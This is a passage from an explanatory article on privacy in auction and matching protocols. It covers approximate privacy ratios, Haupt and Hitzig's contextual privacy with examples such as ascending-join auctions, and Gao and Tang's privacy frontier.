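| Ann's value is 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The *worst-case* ratio is the largest entry, 4, the same as for sealed bids. The *average-case* ratio is the average of the entries, weighted by each cell's probability. If all cells are equally likely, it is 32/16, or 2. In that case, the average over a strip can also be found by counting the pieces the protocol cuts it into. For example, bisection cuts the first column into three pieces, and the column's entries (4, 4, 2 and 2) average 3.

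### Outsiders and opponents

These figures are *objective* ratios, which measure what an auctioneer or eavesdropper learns, starting with no knowledge of either value. The *subjective* ratio measures what the bidders learn about each other. Each bidder already knows their own value, so this ratio compares cells only within one row or column. If Ann's value is 1 and she loses, she learns from the outcome that Ben's value is 2, 3 or 4. Under bisection, she also learns whether it is 2. The average ratio is 1.19 for what Ann learns and 1.81 for what Ben learns, and the difference comes only from the rule for ties. Feigenbaum and colleagues use the larger figure as the protocol's subjective ratio. They assume that bidders hear each other's answers, so the figure overstates what bidders learn if they answer the auctioneer privately.

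The gap between the two ratios can be very large. In the *millionaires' problem*, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed, two people want to learn only which of them is richer. On the same grid, with ties again going to Ann, the outcome "Ann" fills a triangle of ten cells and "Ben" a triangle of six. But protocols can produce only rectangles, and no two cells on the diagonal can share one. For example, a rectangle containing both (1, 1) and (2, 2) would also contain the cell where Ann has 1 and Ben has 2, where Ben is richer. Any protocol must therefore cut Ann's triangle into at least four pieces and, by a similar argument, Ben's into at least three. The average objective ratio is then at least (10 × 4 + 6 × 3)/16, or about 3.6.

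When each value is a *k*-bit number, so that there are 2^*k* possible values, the same argument gives an average of at least 2^*k* − 1/2 + 1/2^(*k*+1). For *k* = 10 this is just over 1,023, and bisection does somewhat worse, at 1,535.5. Yet bisection's average subjective ratio is only *k*/2 + 1, or 6 for *k* = 10. Two millionaires who use bisection would learn fairly little about each other, but an eavesdropper would learn much more.

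The millionaires may also be unlucky, since Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that every protocol for this problem has a worst-case subjective ratio of at least 2^(*k*/2), or 32 for *k* = 10. If every answer so far is consistent with both having 0, the protocol cannot stop until one of them has shown that they have exactly 0, because until then either could be richer. If Ann shows this first and Ben also has 0, he learns her exact wealth, although she would have won with any amount. If Ben shows it first, let *m* be the highest wealth that Ann's answers still allow. When *m* is small, Ben learns that Ann is almost as poor as he is. When *m* is large and Ann has exactly *m*, she learns that Ben has 0, although the outcome would have told her only that he has no more than she does. Reducing either of these last two leaks makes the other worse, and they balance at about 2^(*k*/2).

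Deciding whether to build a bridge can raise the same difficulty. If two taxpayers want it built only when their combined benefit is at least 2^*k* − 1, the problem is equivalent to comparing two fortunes. The government can give them a reason to be truthful by charging each taxpayer whatever part of the cost the other's benefit does not cover. The outcome then includes these payments and so reveals more, which halves the best average objective ratio for *k* = 10 to about 511.

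### What speed costs

In a second-price auction with two bidders and uniform 10-bit values, how much leaks depends heavily on the protocol. The table counts each yes or no as one bit. In the third row, a simple compromise, the price rises in steps of 32 until at least one bidder drops out. If both drop out together, it rises in steps of 1 within that range. The ratios in the other rows follow from formulas that Feigenbaum and colleagues proved.

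| Protocol | Most bits needed | Average objective ratio | Average subjective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending in steps of 1 | 2,046 | 1 | 1 |
| One halving, then ascending | 1,024 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| Steps of 32, then steps of 1 | 124 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| Bisection | 20 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Sealed bids | 20 | 683 | 342 |

Bisection never needs more bits than sealed bids, but it can take up to ten rounds of questions. Its average objective ratio is *k*/2 + 1, compared with about two-thirds of 2^*k* for sealed bids. By this measure, a designer who now collects sealed bids could remove most of the leakage by switching to bisection, which would add a few rounds.

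Some cases are much worse than the average. If both bidders have a value of 511, the outcome alone would leave 513 possible values for Ann, from 511 to 1,023, but her "no" to the first question rules out all but 511. Moving the cut would only expose bidders with other values. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that any auction that keeps dividing the range in a fixed proportion has a worst-case ratio of at least 2^(*k*/2), or 32 here. Ordinary bisection reaches 1,024 when both values are 0.

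That proof left open whether another protocol could be both fast and nearly private, and Feigenbaum and colleagues listed lower bounds on the average ratio as an open problem. *The Hardness of Being Private* (Ada, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) settled both questions for the two-bidder auction, with bounds that are tight up to constant factors. To keep the worst-case ratio below any fixed number, a protocol needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with *k*. When values are uniformly distributed, a protocol that uses at most *r* bits has an average ratio at least proportional to *k*/log(*r*/*k*).

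The auction with steps of 32 helps explain this formula. More generally, an auctioneer could divide the range into 2^*m* blocks, raise the price block by block, and repeat this inside a block whenever both bidders drop out together. This takes about *k*/*m* stages, each of which needs up to about 2^(*m*+1) bits and cuts each strip at most once more. The ratio is therefore roughly *k*/*m*, and log(*r*/*k*) is roughly *m*. To halve the leakage, the auctioneer must double *m*, which roughly squares the number of blocks. Ada and colleagues' bound implies that no other design can do much better.

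Ada and colleagues also proved a conjecture of Feigenbaum and colleagues about a different problem, in which two people each hold a subset of *k* items and want to know which items they have in common. For this problem, the average subjective ratio grows exponentially with *k* however long the protocol runs. If Ann and Ben go through the list item by item and Ann always answers first, Ben learns whether she has each item even when he doesn't have it himself. The average ratio is 1.5 for one item, and the ratios multiply, so for ten items it is about 58.

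### More than two bidders

*On Communication Protocols that Compute Almost Privately* (Comi, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) shows that for two people, some protocol has an average ratio of at most 4 under uniform values. This holds whenever every outcome fills a rectangle, as in the two-bidder auction. The proof uses a theorem from computational geometry that repeated straight cuts can always separate a set of rectangles without breaking any of them into more than four pieces. This may take up to four times as many cuts as there are rectangles, so the protocol is not guaranteed to be fast.

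The guarantee fails for three people. Comi and colleagues constructed a three-input function for which the average ratio grows in proportion to 2^*k* if each question asks whether an input lies in a given range, even with unlimited communication. They concluded that the measure may not give good bounds for three or more participants. Their function is artificial, and the result does not show how much a three-bidder auction has to leak.

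The ascending auction, at least, does much worse with a third bidder. When Ann buys the painting for 3, the outcome shows only that the higher of the two losing values is 3. If values are whole numbers from 1 upwards, five pairs of losing values fit: (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The auctioneer saw Cara leave at 2 and Ben at 3 and so knows which pair is correct, which makes the ratio 5. With three bidders and uniform 10-bit values, the average ratio is about 1,000, compared with 1 for two bidders.

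### What the ratio leaves out

Such a large ratio does not necessarily mean serious harm, because it weights every distinction equally. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that a bidder may feel very differently about an auctioneer who knows that her bid is between 995 and 1,005 and one who knows that it is between 5 and 15, though both ranges contain 11 values. They suggest alternative measures that account for the distance between the values still possible, or for whether a very different value remains plausible enough for a participant to deny the true one.

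An average ratio can also hide rare but severe disclosures. Under uniform values, cutting a strip of 1,000 cells in half gives an average ratio of 2, and so does cutting off a single cell. But halving always discloses something, while cutting off one cell discloses almost nothing 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise reveals someone's value exactly. A designer who wants to avoid such disclosures should look at the worst case too.

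The results also depend on which values are likely. If both bidders nearly always valued the item at 511, bisection's average objective ratio would be about 513 instead of 6. Feigenbaum and colleagues conjectured that a ratio proportional to *k* is achievable for any distribution. For the two-bidder auction, the conjecture is interesting only if the protocol must be fast, since the ascending auction always achieves a ratio of 1. Measuring sets of cells by their probability instead of their size would not solve the problem, as they show with a protocol that reveals only whether a value is 0. This usually reveals the exact value if it is almost certainly 0, and very little if it almost certainly isn't, but the average ratio of probabilities is the same in both cases.

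The trade-off can look much milder under a different measure. In *On quantum and approximate privacy*, Klauck measured leakage in bits of information and allowed a small chance of a wrong result. For the two-bidder second-price outcome, the leakage and the chance of error can then both be as small as one likes, with communication that grows only as a power of *k*.

Finally, the ratio counts only what a protocol reveals beyond the outcome. If the choice rule itself required the auctioneer to publish every bid, sealed bids would score a perfect 1. The ratio can therefore help a designer choose between protocols for the same rule, but it is a poor guide to which rule protects people better. Gao and Tang compare protocols without computing a number. They rank one protocol above another only if it reveals no more to the auctioneer or to any bidder, and strictly less to at least one of them. Their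 comparison needs no assumptions about likely values, but it cannot rank two protocols when each hides something that the other reveals.

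## What must the designer learn if it can only question people one at a time?

Haupt and Hitzig look for anything the designer learns about a participant that makes no difference to the outcome. They do not compute a number either. Their designer questions one person at a time and cannot forget the answers.

Cryptography could hide much more, but it isn't always practical. Google's advertising auctions run in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for heavy computation. Participants also have to believe that the cryptography protects them, whereas someone who has answered three plain questions knows exactly what she revealed. In a survey that Haupt and Hitzig cite, only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages end to end.

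### A tree of questions

A protocol in this model is a tree. At the root, the designer knows only the set of all possible lists of types. Each question goes to one participant ("Is your value above 3?"), and the answer rules out the lists that don't fit it. The questions stop when all the remaining lists lead to the same outcome under the choice rule *φ*. Participants could also answer in advance, sealing each answer in its own envelope, and the designer could open only the envelopes the tree calls for and return the rest.

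Let *t* be one participant's type and *r* the types of all the others. A protocol causes a *contextual privacy violation* for this participant if, for some other type *t*′, it lets the designer distinguish (*t*, *r*) from (*t*′, *r*) even though *φ*(*t*, *r*) = *φ*(*t*′, *r*). A protocol is *contextually private* if it causes no violation for any participant at any combination of types. A choice rule is contextually private if some protocol for it is.

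Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara submit sealed bids of 5, 3 and 2 for the painting in a second-price auction. The auctioneer violates Ann's and Cara's privacy, because the winner and price would have been the same if Ann's value had been 6 or Cara's had been 1. The auctioneer does not violate Ben's privacy, because any other value of his would have changed the price or the winner.

Haupt and Hitzig consider only deterministic rules and protocols. Otherwise a designer could justify learning everyone's exact type by adopting a rule that, with some tiny probability, makes the outcome depend on those types.

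Their first example has two people and two objects. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a clock and a lamp, and each will get one. A person's type is the object they prefer. If they prefer different objects, the designer gives each their favourite. If both want the clock, Ann gets it, and if both want the lamp, Ben gets it.

| | Ben prefers the clock | Ben prefers the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Ann prefers the clock | Ann clock, Ben lamp | Ann clock, Ben lamp |
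| Ann prefers the lamp | Ann lamp, Ben clock | Ann clock, Ben lamp |

If the designer asks Ann first and Ben prefers the lamp, Ann gets the clock whatever she says, so the designer has learned her preference unnecessarily. If the designer asks Ben first and Ann prefers the clock, Ben's answer likewise has no effect on what he gets. The designer has to ask one of them first, so the rule is not contextually private.

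The designer could instead let Ann choose and give Ben the other object. Her answer then always decides what she gets, and the designer doesn't need to ask Ben anything. Of the four efficient rules for this problem, only the two that give one person the whole decision pass the test. The other two divide the ties between Ann and Ben.

### Pivotal together but not alone

Suppose Ann prefers the clock and Ben the lamp. If only one of them had the opposite preference, the outcome would be the same, but if both did, they would swap objects. A participant is *pivotal* if changing their type would change the outcome while the others' types stay fixed. Ann and Ben are pivotal together but not individually, and the central theorem in the April 2024 version of the paper is that this always forces a violation.

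To state it, let *θ* be a list of everyone's types, and give each member of some group a second possible type. Write *θ*(*i*) for the list in which only member *i* has switched to the second type, and *θ*(all) for the list in which the whole group has switched. Suppose that

*φ*(*θ*(*i*)) = *φ*(*θ*) for every member *i*, but *φ*(*θ*(all)) ≠ *φ*(*θ*).

Then every protocol that questions people one at a time violates the privacy of at least one member of the group when the true list is *θ*.

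The proof uses all the lists in which each group member has either of their two types and everyone outside the group keeps theirs. The protocol must separate *θ* from *θ*(all), because their outcomes differ. So when the true list is *θ*, some answer must be the first to rule out any of these lists. Each question goes to a single person, so that answer came from some member *i* and told *i*'s two types apart. It therefore separated *θ* from *θ*(*i*), which is a violation against *i* because the two lists have the same outcome.

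For a group of two, this gives the Corners Lemma, which earlier versions of the paper relied on. The theorem also identifies the lists of types at which someone must lose privacy.

The second-price rule fails for the same reason as it did without an auctioneer. When Ben and Cara tie for second place behind Ann, lowering both of their bids would change the price, but lowering only one would not. Whatever the auctioneer asks, it will therefore learn something about Ben or Cara that it doesn't need to determine the outcome.

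This argument depends on a tie, and exact ties may be rare when people can bid to the cent. Without a tie, changing the second-highest value changes the price, so the runner-up is always pivotal alone. The theorem then does not apply, but a rule can still fail.

### Inseparable types

A complete test starts with a set of possible types for each participant and considers every combination of types from these sets. Two types in a participant's set are *directly inseparable* if both lead to the same outcome for at least one combination of the others' types. They are *inseparable* if a chain of directly inseparable types connects them. Haupt and Hitzig prove that a choice rule fails to be contextually private if and only if there are sets for which the outcome varies but all the types in each participant's set are inseparable.

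If such a selection exists, the designer must at some point ask a question that divides it. The first such question sorts one person's types into groups. Since a chain connects all her types, the question must separate two neighbours in the chain, and for some combination of the others' types that the designer has not yet ruled out, separating them makes no difference to the outcome. If no such selection exists, then whenever the outcome is still open, somebody's remaining types fall into groups that no chain connects. The designer can safely ask that person which group her type is in, and repeat this process until the outcome is settled. These questions extend the safe cuts of the two-person theory to any number of people.

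The test shows that the second-price rule fails even without ties. Haupt and Hitzig use nine different values, three for each bidder. Here, Ann's value can be 0, 2 or 5, Ben's can be 3, 7 or 8, and Cara's can be 1, 4 or 6.

| These values are inseparable | because if the others have | the outcome is always |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's 0, 2 and 5 | Ben 7, Cara 6 | Ben wins and pays 6 |
| Ben's 3, 7 and 8 | Ann 0, Cara 1 | Ben wins and pays 1 |
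| Cara's 4 and 6 | Ann 0, Ben 3 | Cara wins and pays 3 |
| Cara's 1 and 4 | Ann 5, Ben 7 | Ben wins and pays 5 |

No two bidders can tie, yet whoever first gives an answer that narrows down these values may be giving it for nothing.

### Rules that pass

In a *serial dictatorship*, participants take turns, in a fixed order, choosing from the remaining objects. Each reveals only her favourite among those objects, and any other answer would have given her a different object. The designer never learns how she ranks the objects already taken, or the ones she passed over. The first-price rule meets the privacy requirement when run as a descending auction for a similar reason, since a bidder who says yes gets the object at that price.

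Both also pass a stricter test, under which the designer may learn something about a person only if it affects what that person gets. The second-price auction fails this test because the runner-up's value changes what the winner pays but not what he himself gets. Haupt and Hitzig show that the first-price auction is the only efficient and individually rational auction that passes. For assigning objects, serial dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that pass and do not favour particular objects.

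### Rules that fail

In house exchange, everyone starts with a house, and the designer looks for trades. Suppose the rule must be efficient and individually rational, and everyone except Ann and Ben likes their own house best. Individual rationality then requires that everyone else keep their house. Ann and Ben each like either their own house best or the other's. If one of them prefers their own, that person must keep it, and the other must also stay put because no other house is free. If each prefers the other's house, efficiency requires a swap.

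| | Ben prefers his own | Ben prefers Ann's |
|---|---|---|
| Ann prefers her own | Both stay | Both stay |
| Ann prefers Ben's | Both stay | They swap |

When Ann and Ben both prefer to keep their own houses, changing one person's preference would not change the outcome, but changing both would, so the designer must violate the privacy of one of them. Privacy is also violated if only Ann wants to trade and the designer asks her first, because the designer learns that she prefers Ben's house to her own even though no trade follows. The argument covers every efficient and individually rational rule, including *top trading cycles*, the standard procedure for such exchanges.

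School admissions have the same difficulty. A matching is *stable* if no student prefers another school that admitted someone with a lower score at that school. In Haupt and Hitzig's model, a student's type includes a ranking of schools and a score at each. Suppose Ann and Ben are applying to two schools, North and South, which have one place each.

| | Prefers | Score at North | Score at South |
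|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's first type | North | 90 | 60 |
| Ann's second type | South | 70 | 80 |
| Ben's first type | South | 60 | 90 |
| Ben's second type | North | 80 | 70 |

With their first types, Ann goes to North and Ben to South. If only Ben switches to his second type, both want North, and Ann still gets it, by 90 to 80. If only Ann switches, both want South, and Ben still gets it, by 90 to 80. But if both switch, each wants the other's place and has the higher score there, so a stable rule must swap their places. The result holds for every stable rule whenever there are at least two students, at least two schools and no spare places. It therefore covers *deferred acceptance*, in which students apply to schools in order of preference and schools provisionally keep their best applicants.

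*Double auctions* match several buyers with several sellers at a single price. With two buyers and two sellers, each trading one unit, an efficient price must lie between the two middle values. Suppose every value is either low or high. If three or more values are the same, the price must equal that value. With two of each, the rule may set any price from low to high. Suppose it sets a price above the low value. Then, starting from four low values, one person switching to high doesn't change the price, but two people switching raises it. If the rule sets the low price instead, the same argument works starting from four high values, with two people switching to low. Either way, two people are pivotal together but not alone. Haupt and Hitzig apply the test here to the price itself.

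Median voting is a simpler example. Suppose three people vote on the office temperature, the middle vote wins, and all three want 20 degrees. One person switching to 22 would not change the result, but two would. Haupt and Hitzig prove that questioning people one at a time cannot preserve privacy for a whole family of median rules. Their proof does not cover the rules that pick the highest or lowest vote, but those fail too, because finding a maximum without identifying who cast it involves the same OR that stops bidders from privately computing only the highest bid.

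### Choosing whom to expose

A designer committed to one of these rules can still try to limit the violations. Haupt and Hitzig list every violation under a protocol, recording the person affected and everyone's types when it occurs. One protocol is better than another for the same rule if its violations are a proper subset of the other's. A protocol is *maximally contextually private* if no other is better. This comparison doesn't require probabilities, but it often leaves several maximal protocols that protect different people.

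Their example has four bidders in a second-price auction, with whole-number values from 1 to 10. Ann's value is 4, Ben's is 3, Cara's is 8 and Dan's is 2, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Cara should win and pay 4. In an ordinary ascending auction, the designer asks everyone still in the bidding at each price, and so learns that Ben's value is 3 and Dan's is 2, though neither exact value is needed to choose the winner or set the price.

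The *ascending-join* auction keeps only two bidders active at a time. The others wait, and one of them joins when an active bidder drops out.

| Question | Answers, in order |
|---|---|
| Above 1? | Ben yes, Ann yes |
| Above 2? | Ben yes, Ann yes |
| Above 3? | Ben no, Cara yes, Ann yes |
| Above 4? | Cara yes, Ann no, Dan no |

Dan answers only once, and the auctioneer learns only that his value is at most 4, which the price implies anyway. Only Ben's privacy suffers.

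The first question has to go to Ben. Ann wins ties, so if everyone else had a value of 1, she would win at a price of 1 whatever she answered. Cara or Dan might turn out to be a loser whom the auctioneer could have left alone until the end. Ben cannot win with a value of 1, because Ann comes before him in ties. Only Ann is ahead of him, so there are not two people ahead of him, one to win and the other to set the price.

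In general, this auction protects the winner and every loser who comes after both the winner and the runner-up in the order. For *k* identical objects, the auctioneer keeps *k* + 1 bidders active. Haupt and Hitzig focus on this auction in the abstract of their December 2025 revision, and attribute its privacy to delaying the questions to the bidders it protects. The auctioneer learns less, but Gao and Tang find that the bidders learn more than in an ordinary ascending auction.

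The *overdescending-join* auction starts at the highest price and is meant to protect the losers' privacy. It is a variant of a design that the economist Ronald Harstad patented, in which the price keeps falling after the winner accepts, until it reaches the second-highest value. Ann waits at first while the other three answer.

| Question | Answers, in order |
|---|---|
| Above 9? Above 8? | Ben, Cara and Dan no each time |
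| Above 7? | Ben no, Cara yes, Ann no, Dan no |
| Above 6? Above 5? Above 4? | Ann, Ben and Dan no each time |
| Above 3? | Ann yes |

The auctioneer now knows that Cara's value is exactly 8, although she would have won at the same price with a value of 9 or 10. In exchange, it has learned only that Ben and Dan have values of at most 4.

| What the auctioneer learns | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
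| Ascending | 4 | 3 (violation) | Above 4 | 2 (violation) |
| Ascending-join | 4 | 3 (violation) | Above 4 | At most 4 |
| Overdescending-join | 4 | At most 4 | 8 (violation) | At most 4 |

In the April 2024 version, Haupt and Hitzig conclude that both join auctions are maximal and that neither is better than the other. Losers' protection is not quite complete, however. If Ann had 3 and Ben had 4, Ann would say no to "Above 3?" and Ben would then say yes. The auctioneer would learn that Ann was below 4, although the outcome would have been the same if she had 4.

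The choice of auction depends on what the designer might do with the information it learns. Advertisers who fear that Google will use their losing bids to set their future minimum prices need an auction that protects losers' privacy. Protecting winners' privacy mattered more when the US government bought back broadcast spectrum in the auction that Milgrom and Segal analysed.

A designer who has a good idea of the likely result can do better still by guessing it. If the auctioneer guesses that Ann's value will set the price at 4, it can ask everyone whether their value is above 4 and then ask Ann whether hers is exactly 4. With the values above, this violates nobody's privacy. But if Ann's value were 6, the price would be 6, and the auctioneer would have learned unnecessarily that Ben's and Dan's values were at or below 4.

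### Do bidders still answer truthfully?

In the ascending-join auction, telling the truth is *obviously dominant*, a standard introduced by the economist Shengwu Li. It requires that the worst result of following a strategy be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. While the price is below her value, a truthful bidder stays in and at worst leaves later with nothing, which is also the most she could get by leaving now. Once the price reaches her value, she cannot gain by staying in.

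The overdescending-join auction is strategy-proof, but the reason is less obvious. If Cara says her value is above 7, she may pay 8 and gain nothing. If she denies it, she may still win, and may pay very little if the others have low values. To see that she should answer truthfully, she has to understand that denying it can lose her the object but cannot lower the price. After she has won, the other three can no longer affect their own results, so they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A runner-up who wanted Cara to pay more could claim a value of 7.

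These guarantees matter if people answer each question as it is asked. If they seal all their answers in envelopes beforehand, they face the same incentives as in a sealed-bid auction, no matter how few envelopes the designer opens.

### Counting without naming

An auctioneer could also ask how many bidders would pay more than some price, without asking who they are. Whether this helps protect their privacy depends on what the auctioneer hears.

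*Contextual Privacy*, a conference poster (Haupt and Hitzig 2022), lists the second-price auction and, under some conditions, the efficient double auction among the rules that can be run privately once the designer may ask counting questions. It defines these as questions that return the number of people who meet a condition. In the April 2024 version of the paper, that number reveals too much. Suppose Ann values the item at 5 and Ben and Cara both value it at 3, so three bidders have values above 2. If Ben's value were 2 instead, the count would fall to two, but Ann would still win and pay 3. The theorem about groups that are pivotal together but not alone therefore applies to exact counts too.

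The positive result holds if the auctioneer can ask a weaker question, "Is exactly one bidder above this price?", which an earlier full version of the paper allows. For the four bidders, the answer is no at 1, 2 and 3 and yes at 4. The auctioneer then asks the bidders in turn whether they are above 4 until Cara says yes, and never learns that Ann set the price. The method works if the highest value is unique. Otherwise, the number of bidders above the price may drop from two to zero without ever being one.

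This takes more trust than questioning people one at a time, because someone has to do the counting. Haupt and Hitzig illustrate it with anonymous sealed envelopes, one for each bidder at each price, which the auctioneer opens from the lowest price upwards. The auctioneer would see the exact number, so full protection requires a clerk or a machine that reports only whether the number is one. Even without that, anonymous envelopes would stop a seller from linking a losing bid to a particular advertiser, a link the seller needs to set personal minimum prices.

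According to the poster, counting does not make deferred acceptance or top trading cycles contextually private. Schools can find a stable matching by raising their minimum scores until none has more applicants than places, and a designer can check the demand at each school by counting. But different answers can lead to the same matching, so the designer learns more than it needs. The earlier version of the paper avoids this with more complex questions, each of which checks whether a whole list of minimum scores fills every school correctly. That protocol is contextually private only if the minimum scores are treated as part of the outcome.

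### Other ways to rank protocols

Milgrom and Segal had already proposed a narrower standard, *unconditional winner privacy*, under which the designer may learn nothing about the winner beyond what the outcome requires. Both the ordinary ascending auction and the ascending-join auction meet it, because in each the auctioneer learns only that Cara's value is more than 4. The standard therefore gives an auctioneer no reason to protect Dan's privacy.

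Two papers compare protocols by *relative informativeness*: Segal's 2007 paper on the communication that choice rules require, and Andrew Mackenzie and Yu Zhou's 2022 paper on mechanisms that offer people menus of possible outcomes. One protocol is less informative than another if the other separates every pair of type lists that the first separates, and at least one more. Every violation involves separating two lists, so the less informative protocol produces no violation that the other avoids.

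The reverse does not hold, because a list of violations shows whether the designer learned something superfluous, but not how much. If the price is 4, an auctioneer who learns that Ben's value is at most 3 commits the same violation against him as one who learns that it is exactly 3. This makes it easier to search for maximal protocols. For rules such as the second-price auction, Haupt and Hitzig show that a designer can replace any protocol with one that moves each bidder's threshold up or down one step at a time, without adding violations. But the extra steps may reveal Ben's exact value where the original protocol revealed only a range, and Ben may well care about the difference.

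## Does keeping information from the designer reveal more to the other participants?

Bidders often have more to fear from one another than from the auctioneer. In 2006 the US Federal Communications Commission sold wireless licences for over $13 billion in a multi-round auction where companies could see their rivals' bids. SpectrumCo used the early bids to estimate the other bidders' budgets. By round 15 it could predict that the smaller licences would sell at a steep discount, and it switched to them before any other major bidder did. Gao and Tang cite an insiders' account by Jeremy Bulow and colleagues, who estimate that SpectrumCo saved over $1.1 billion compared with the average price its competitors paid.

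An auctioneer who asks fewer questions can make this exposure worse. In the descending auction for the painting, Ben and Cara kept their values from the auctioneer but learned Ann's. Gao and Tang (2025) prove that under many choice rules, a designer who questions people one at a time must let either the auctioneer or the bidders learn something unnecessary.

### A question that never comes

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only bidders in a first-price auction, each values the item at either 0 or 1, and Ann wins ties. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, and a bidder with value 1 bids some amount *b* between 0 and 1.

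| | Ben's value is 0 | Ben's value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's value is 0 | Ann pays 0 | Ben pays *b* |
| Ann's value is 1 | Ann pays *b* | Ann pays *b* |

Ann's value always affects the outcome, so the auctioneer has to learn it. Ben's value matters only if Ann's is 0. In a descending auction, the auctioneer therefore first asks Ann whether she will pay *b*. If she says yes, the auction ends; if she says no, the auctioneer asks Ben. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer always hears from both.

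| | Learns from sealed bids | Learns from the descending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer | Both values | Ann's value, and Ben's only if Ann's is 0 |
| Ann, if her value is 0 | Ben's value | Ben's value |
| Ann, if her value is 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ben, if his value is 0 | Nothing | Ann's value |
| Ben, if his value is 1 | Ann's value | Ann's value |

In the descending auction, Ben is not asked a question when Ann's value is 1, but he can infer her answer from this. If his value is 0, he loses in any case, and with sealed bids he would learn nothing more. In the descending auction, he also learns whether Ann agreed to pay *b*, because he is asked a question exactly when she has refused.

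The auctioneer can't solve this by asking Ben a question just for show after Ann has accepted. If Ben can tell that the question isn't genuine, he learns that Ann accepted. If he can't, he answers truthfully and the auctioneer learns his value.

### The indistinguishable corners condition

To state the general result, let *t* be one bidder's type and *r* the types of all the others, as before. Three things follow from them under a given protocol:

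- *A*(*t*, *r*) is the auctioneer's record, which contains every question and every answer.
- *B*(*t*, *r*) is the bidder's record, which contains her own type, the questions she received, her answers and what she sees of the outcome.
- *w*(*t*, *r*) is what she sees of the outcome, namely whether she won and what she pays.

The auctioneer can tell two lists of types apart if they produce different records *A*, and the bidder can if they produce different records *B*. The bidder's record includes the order of the questions she is asked but not the time between them, so a bidder who timed the questions might learn more.

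A choice rule *φ* violates the *indistinguishable corners condition* for this bidder if there are two types *t* and *t*′ for her, and two combinations *r* and *r*′ for the others, such that

*φ*(*t*, *r*) = *φ*(*t*′, *r*), *w*(*t*, *r*) = *w*(*t*, *r*′) and *φ*(*t*, *r*′) ≠ *φ*(*t*′, *r*′).

So the difference between *t* and *t*′ matters when the others have *r*′ but not when they have *r*. A bidder of type *t* sees the same result in both cases. In the example, Ben's values of 0 and 1 are *t* and *t*′, and Ann's value is 1 in *r* and 0 in *r*′.

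Gao and Tang prove that if a rule violates this condition for a bidder, no protocol can both avoid contextual privacy violations against her and reveal nothing to her beyond what she could infer from her own type and *w*.

To see why, suppose the auctioneer avoids the violation at *r*, so that *A*(*t*, *r*) = *A*(*t*′, *r*). Then *t* and *t*′ give the same answer to every question she receives at *r*. At *r*′ the two types lead to different outcomes, so she must receive a question that they answer differently. With type *t*, she therefore receives a question at *r*′ that she doesn't receive at *r*, and *B*(*t*, *r*) ≠ *B*(*t*, *r*′). She learns something about the others, although her result is the same in both cases. The auctioneer can prevent this only by asking her the same question at *r*, where the answer has no use.

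The embedded OR, which rules out unconditional privacy, requires three of the four outcomes to be identical. A violation of the new condition requires only that two be identical and that a third look the same to one bidder. Every embedded OR therefore violates the new condition, but many violations contain no embedded OR. The first-price rule, for example, has no embedded OR but violates the condition for every bidder once each has at least four possible values, because a losing bidder normally doesn't see who won or at what price.

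The second-price rule has both kinds of violation. Suppose Ann's value is 5, Ben's is 2 or 4, and Cara's is 1 or 3. If Ben has 4, Ann pays 4 whichever value Cara has. If Ben has 2, Ann pays 2 or 3, depending on Cara. These four cases contain no embedded OR, because the price takes three different values. But Cara always loses, so either the auctioneer sometimes learns her value without needing it to set the price, or she learns something about Ben's value.

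### The Privacy Frontier

The theorem does not determine which protocols are worth considering. One protocol dominates another for the same rule if it reveals less to somebody and no more to anybody else. The *Privacy Frontier* consists of the protocols that no other protocol dominates.

Checking directly whether a protocol is on the frontier would mean comparing it with every other way of carrying out the rule. Gao and Tang give two conditions that involve only the protocol and together guarantee that it is on the frontier.

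*Ex-post potential pivotality* concerns what the auctioneer learns. Whenever *A*(*t*, *r*) ≠ *A*(*t*′, *r*), there must be some *r*′ (possibly *r* itself) for which

*φ*(*t*, *r*′) ≠ *φ*(*t*′, *r*′), and either *B*(*t*, *r*) = *B*(*t*, *r*′) or *B*(*t*′, *r*) = *B*(*t*′, *r*′).

If the auctioneer distinguishes between two types of a bidder, the difference must matter in some situation that the bidder, with one of those types, could not rule out. The bidder then can't conclude that the auctioneer's question was pointless, even if it was.

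*No avoidable bidder distinctions* concerns what the bidders learn. Let *K*(*t*, *r*) be the set of the bidder's types that the auctioneer still considers possible at the end. The condition is that

if *w*(*t*, *r*) = *w*(*t*, *r*′) and *K*(*t*, *r*) = *K*(*t*, *r*′), then *B*(*t*, *r*) = *B*(*t*, *r*′).

A bidder may therefore tell two situations apart only if she sees different results or if the auctioneer learns different things about her.

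If a protocol meets both conditions, a rival that reveals no more to anyone can't reveal less to anyone either. Suppose such a rival didn't let the auctioneer distinguish *t* from *t*′ at *r*, although the original did. Pivotality guarantees an *r*′ at which the auctioneer must distinguish them. By the argument about missing questions, the bidder could then tell *r* from *r*′, which she couldn't do under the original protocol. So the rival must tell the auctioneer exactly as much as the original. The second condition then implies that the bidders can't learn less either, because everything they learn comes from their results or from differences in what the auctioneer has to find out about them.

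These conditions place three of the four standard auctions on the frontier, provided that the bidders' possible values overlap enough.

The descending auction is included because the auctioneer learns nothing beyond the outcome. Each distinction the auction makes changes the outcome, so pivotality holds with *r*′ = *r*. The losers learn the winner's value, but only from the point at which the questions stopped.

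The sealed-bid first-price auction is at the opposite end. Suppose Cara loses, and the auctioneer knows whether her value is 1 or 2. If it is 1, she sees only that she lost. As far as she knows, the highest rival value could be 1.5, in which case she would have won with a value of 2. If the auctioneer asked whether her value was 1 or 2 only when the answer affected the outcome, she would learn whether it did.

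The ascending auction is on the frontier because the same reasoning applies to its losers, and the auctioneer learns no more about the winner than the outcome requires.

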